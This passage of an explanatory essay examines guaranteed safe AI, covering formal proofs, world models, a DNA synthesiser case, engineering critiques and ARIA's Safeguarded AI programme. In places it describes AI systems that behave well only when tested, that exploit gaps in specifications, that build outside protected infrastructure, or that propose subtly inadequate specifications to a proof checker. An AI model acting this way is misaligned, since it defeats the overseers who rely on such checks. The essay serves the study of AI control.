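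away from anybody in front of it. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, that comes to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres.

The goal of the AI that wrote the plan may be to reach the recipient, to reach the nearest yellow mark, or even to injure patients. Whatever the AI's goal is, the robot moves only if the plan keeps the distance.

Checking a plan and its proof avoids two of the main difficulties with inspection. A system that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass any number of tests, but a valid proof covers every situation in the formal model, whether or not the system is being tested. The size of the network also matters much less, because the checker reads only the plan and the proof, and neither needs to refer to the weights.

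Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the same check into hardware. Their "provable contract" is a secure device that allows a physical action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Processors would not run uncertified programs, and the machine that makes the DNA and the drones would work only with a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat every one of these checks.

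They also expect that most powerful AI programs in use would no longer be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and then an AI would rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof attached. People would control the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI would never write the proof checker. The rewriting step depends on extracting what a network has learned, which researchers have managed only for small networks and isolated behaviours.

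The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with at least human-level general abilities). The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation its axioms allow. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful adversary may well find.

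For a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, this is right, because a list of every possible run would count as a proof. But the list could be too long to write down, so a system may be safe even though nobody can prove it. And if the axioms leave out some fact about the world, the violation may require circumstances that never occur. The theorem therefore doesn't show that systems without a known proof are unsafe. But nobody could be certain they are safe, and that matters more when an adversary is looking for a weakness.

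### A model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a family of such proposals *guaranteed safe AI*. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia. Each proposal follows the standard procedure that Seshia and colleagues set out in 2017. A *world model* serves as the model of the environment, a *safety specification* states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the AI, or a particular output, against both.

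The world model makes it possible to state a rule about outcomes. Without the model, a specification can limit the robot's speed commands but can't require that nobody gets hurt. The guarantee can be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof of perfect safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the AI itself can remain uninterpretable. Their best reason for expecting this approach to be easier than reading the AI's goals is a comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. A person can check that a rulebook is right, and a short program can use it to reject illegal moves, even if nobody understands how the player chooses among the legal ones. Unlike chess, however, a hospital has no complete rulebook. The researchers accept that whether the model or the AI is easier to understand will vary by domain.

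People are especially hard to model. One proposal is to specify a set of things a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and to require the proof to hold for all of them. In the hospital model, a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, so the proof doesn't cover a child running at 4 metres per second. Raising the limit to 4 would include the child but increase the required distance from 2.5 to 5 metres, and the robot might then never get down a busy corridor.

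The model may also be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A robot that makes one decision per second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. With *ε* at one in a million, the guarantee for the shift is about 97%, but with *ε* at one in ten thousand it is about 6%. The value of *ε* has to come from experience with the real world, because the proof doesn't provide it.

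To limit the damage from a faulty model, the researchers would monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if observations stopped matching the model. They would also authorise the system for a limited time, after which somebody would have to verify it again.

They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This is sensible, but the guarantee may end up too weak to use. Another is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is not very convincing. The AI's model might be in its weights, where nobody can audit it, or the AI might succeed by trying things and correcting its mistakes. A verifier also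 has to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Their third reply is better. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them.

### The DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Two claims about such a machine can sound almost the same.

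The first claim is that the machine refuses every sequence on a certain list. Stated as a theorem, the claim is that for every order *s* that the machine builds, no sequence on the list occurs anywhere in *s*. A short program can make the comparison, and proving it correct would not be much harder than the proof about sorting. The rule could also reject sequences that differ from a listed one in only a few letters, since the program can count the differences. Neither the program nor the checker needs any information about viruses, and it makes no difference whether the customer is a student or a hostile AI.

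Even this theorem assumes without proof that the machine's chemical parts do what the software commands and that nobody has replaced the software or shortened the list. Tegmark and Omohundro propose adding sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys.

The second claim is that the machine never makes anything harmful. A new pathogen would not be on the list, so the proof would need a model that predicts what any sequence might do in a human body, or if someone combined it with other materials. The proof would also need a definition of harm precise enough to classify, for example, a treatment that cures most patients and injures a few.

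*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both claims. It lists "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early applications that need no complex specification or world model. In a later example, the machine must reject anything that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". No existing model of that relationship comes close to what the proof would require. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

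A manufacturer could avoid needing such a model by programming the machine to build only sequences on an approved list. This restriction is as easy to prove as the first claim, and it would block unknown pathogens as well as known ones. But biologists would have to decide which sequences to approve, and no proof would cover their judgement. The machine would also be useless to anyone who wanted to make something new.

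Critics of formal verification for AI distinguish three possibilities. People may be able to specify safety formally, in terms a program can evaluate. They may be able to specify it only informally, in philosophical or even mathematical language that nobody can turn into a program. Or they may never be able to specify it at all. Formal verification requires a specification of the first kind, such as the list of forbidden sequences. "Whatever a group of wise and fully informed people would judge to be harmless" is a reasonable informal specification, but no program can evaluate it. If people's idea of harm has no stable definition, even that specification fails.

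A similar problem arises when the system gives advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which would require a very detailed model of everything that might follow from its answers. An alternative rule, that it must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, seems easier to state. But to verify it, researchers would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, so they would have to look inside the model, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

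### Objections from engineering practice

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which anyone could derive what will happen in the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. They did not prove that the spacecraft would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. In one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

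Even with a complete set of rules, a simulation would need accurate data to start from. One project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes. Simulating a human body would also involve far more cells and time than the 2022 simulation Dickson discusses, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

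These numbers are a strong reason to doubt that a sequence can be proved harmless if the proof has to simulate a body, but they don't apply to a machine that rejects sequences on a list. One reader of Dickson's essay complained that he had attacked the broader claim when Dalrymple and colleagues had also made the narrower one. The complaint is fair, but they did make the broader claim, and a list would not stop the newly designed virus in Tegmark and Omohundro's own scenario.

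Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require frequent and intrusive inspections. This problem applies even to the list, and a small proof checker does not help with it.

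Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users that generates random inputs and checks whether a program's stated properties hold. His first objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that any proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact will be irrelevant. This is a serious obstacle to proving things about a network, but it matters much less when the AI submits a plan with a proof, because then nobody has to verify the network.

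His second objection, which applies to both arrangements, is that a world model moves the problem of safety rather than solving it, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. He estimates that proving DNA is safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says researchers don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, the molecule into which cells copy their DNA.

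He also doubts that verified software can replace learned systems. Machine learning is most useful for tasks that nobody can program explicitly, so a developer who insisted on explicit code would fall behind competitors. He does not think people could stay safe by building only tools that give advice either. Anyone could turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks for the best next action, carries it out automatically and asks again.

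### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro accepted many of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. No program can verify all software, but he sees no need for one, because people can design systems from the start to be provably safe. Melo and colleagues drew the same lesson from Rice's theorem. Omohundro would apply this approach to locks, sensors and power grids as well as to programs.

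He also denied that a proof about a physical system has to simulate it. A weight of mass *m* on a spring, at a distance *x* from its resting point, accelerates according to *m* × *dv*/*dt* = −*kx*, where *v* is its speed and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Its total energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

The rate at which *E* changes is *v*(*m* × *dv*/*dt* + *kx*), which is 0 because the two terms in the brackets cancel. The energy therefore stays constant, and the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point, however long it swings. A simulation would cover only the period simulated. A reader replied that nothing so neat is likely to exist for the behaviour of a thinking machine. Omohundro agreed that such behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still set limits on it and prove that the machine stayed within them.

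His other example was bridges. Engineers have rules for building safe ones, and a proof assistant could check that an AI's design follows those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues, who also use the example, report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are a good model for what proofs can add, but the assurance comes from rules that engineers have tested against a great many real bridges, including ones that collapsed. A proof that a design follows the rules can be no more reliable than the rules, and nobody has comparable rules for new pathogens or for advice to millions of people.

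When another reader asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. This is much narrower than controlling the AI, and easier to achieve. The reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build what it needed outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this a potentially huge problem and said his designs for a lasting solution require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure.

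The AI's goals also still matter inside the protected system, because a specification never covers everything. The hospital's rule prevents collisions, but it allows the robot to park in front of a fire exit. Suppose one approved plan in a thousand does some harm that the rule doesn't cover. An AI with no interest in causing harm would choose such a plan about once in a thousand deliveries, but a hostile one could choose it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. A rule that works well in ordinary use may fail when a capable system searches for ways around it. People can therefore ignore the AI's goals only for harms that the specification excludes, and the less they know about those goals, the more complete the specification has to be.

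### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with a £59 million programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes two aims of the original version from early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped that such demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

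The original programme had separate parts for mathematical tools, for training AI to use them, and for applications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Learned controllers might do this well, but the lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from adopting them.

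In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the selection of applicants for the programme's AI training work and moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities the programme had planned to develop through its own training, and that ARIA would probably have funded none of the teams that were applying. ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

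ARIA then moved the main focus of the applications part to cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round for systems that combine software with physical machinery, although existing projects could continue to their scheduled end. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a reason besides the speed of progress. ARIA had hoped to show a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense as long as the most dangerous models might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

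The revised thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes a free toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to write software, hardware designs and scientific models, along with proofs about them. Cybersecurity comes first because AI is making attacks easier and because there is a precedent. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, one of which was a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify critical components and others to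 attack them.

ARIA's new direction is a change of priorities, and it does not show that the original technical claim was wrong. ARIA does not report that its teams tried and failed to provide guarantees for physical systems. But it cancelled the round that would have taken those demonstrations further, so the claim has been tested less than ARIA first planned.

The change weakens the other half of the original plan, in which demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. A gatekeeper cannot restrain a model that anyone can download and run without it. Omohundro conceded this gap when he said every AI would have to operate within one proven infrastructure. ARIA's own reasons suggest that this is now less likely to happen in time.

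The critics' objections are also weakest in cybersecurity, because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe in symbols than a cell's. ARIA does not give this as its reason. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could verify non-trivial safety properties in the way the proposal requires. Another agreed with much of the criticism but thought the plan worth saving because it might improve software security.

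A more secure firewall would limit what a hostile AI could break into, whatever its goals, but it would not show what those goals were, and ARIA's thesis doesn't claim that it would. Ammann writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully. The programme plans to have AI help write those too. It assumes that AI agents can be very useful without being trusted blindly, but Ammann lists it as an open question how far this depends on the agents being aligned and reliable. A proof checker can catch an agent that submits a false proof, but not one that proposes a subtly inadequate specification and then correctly proves that the system meets it.
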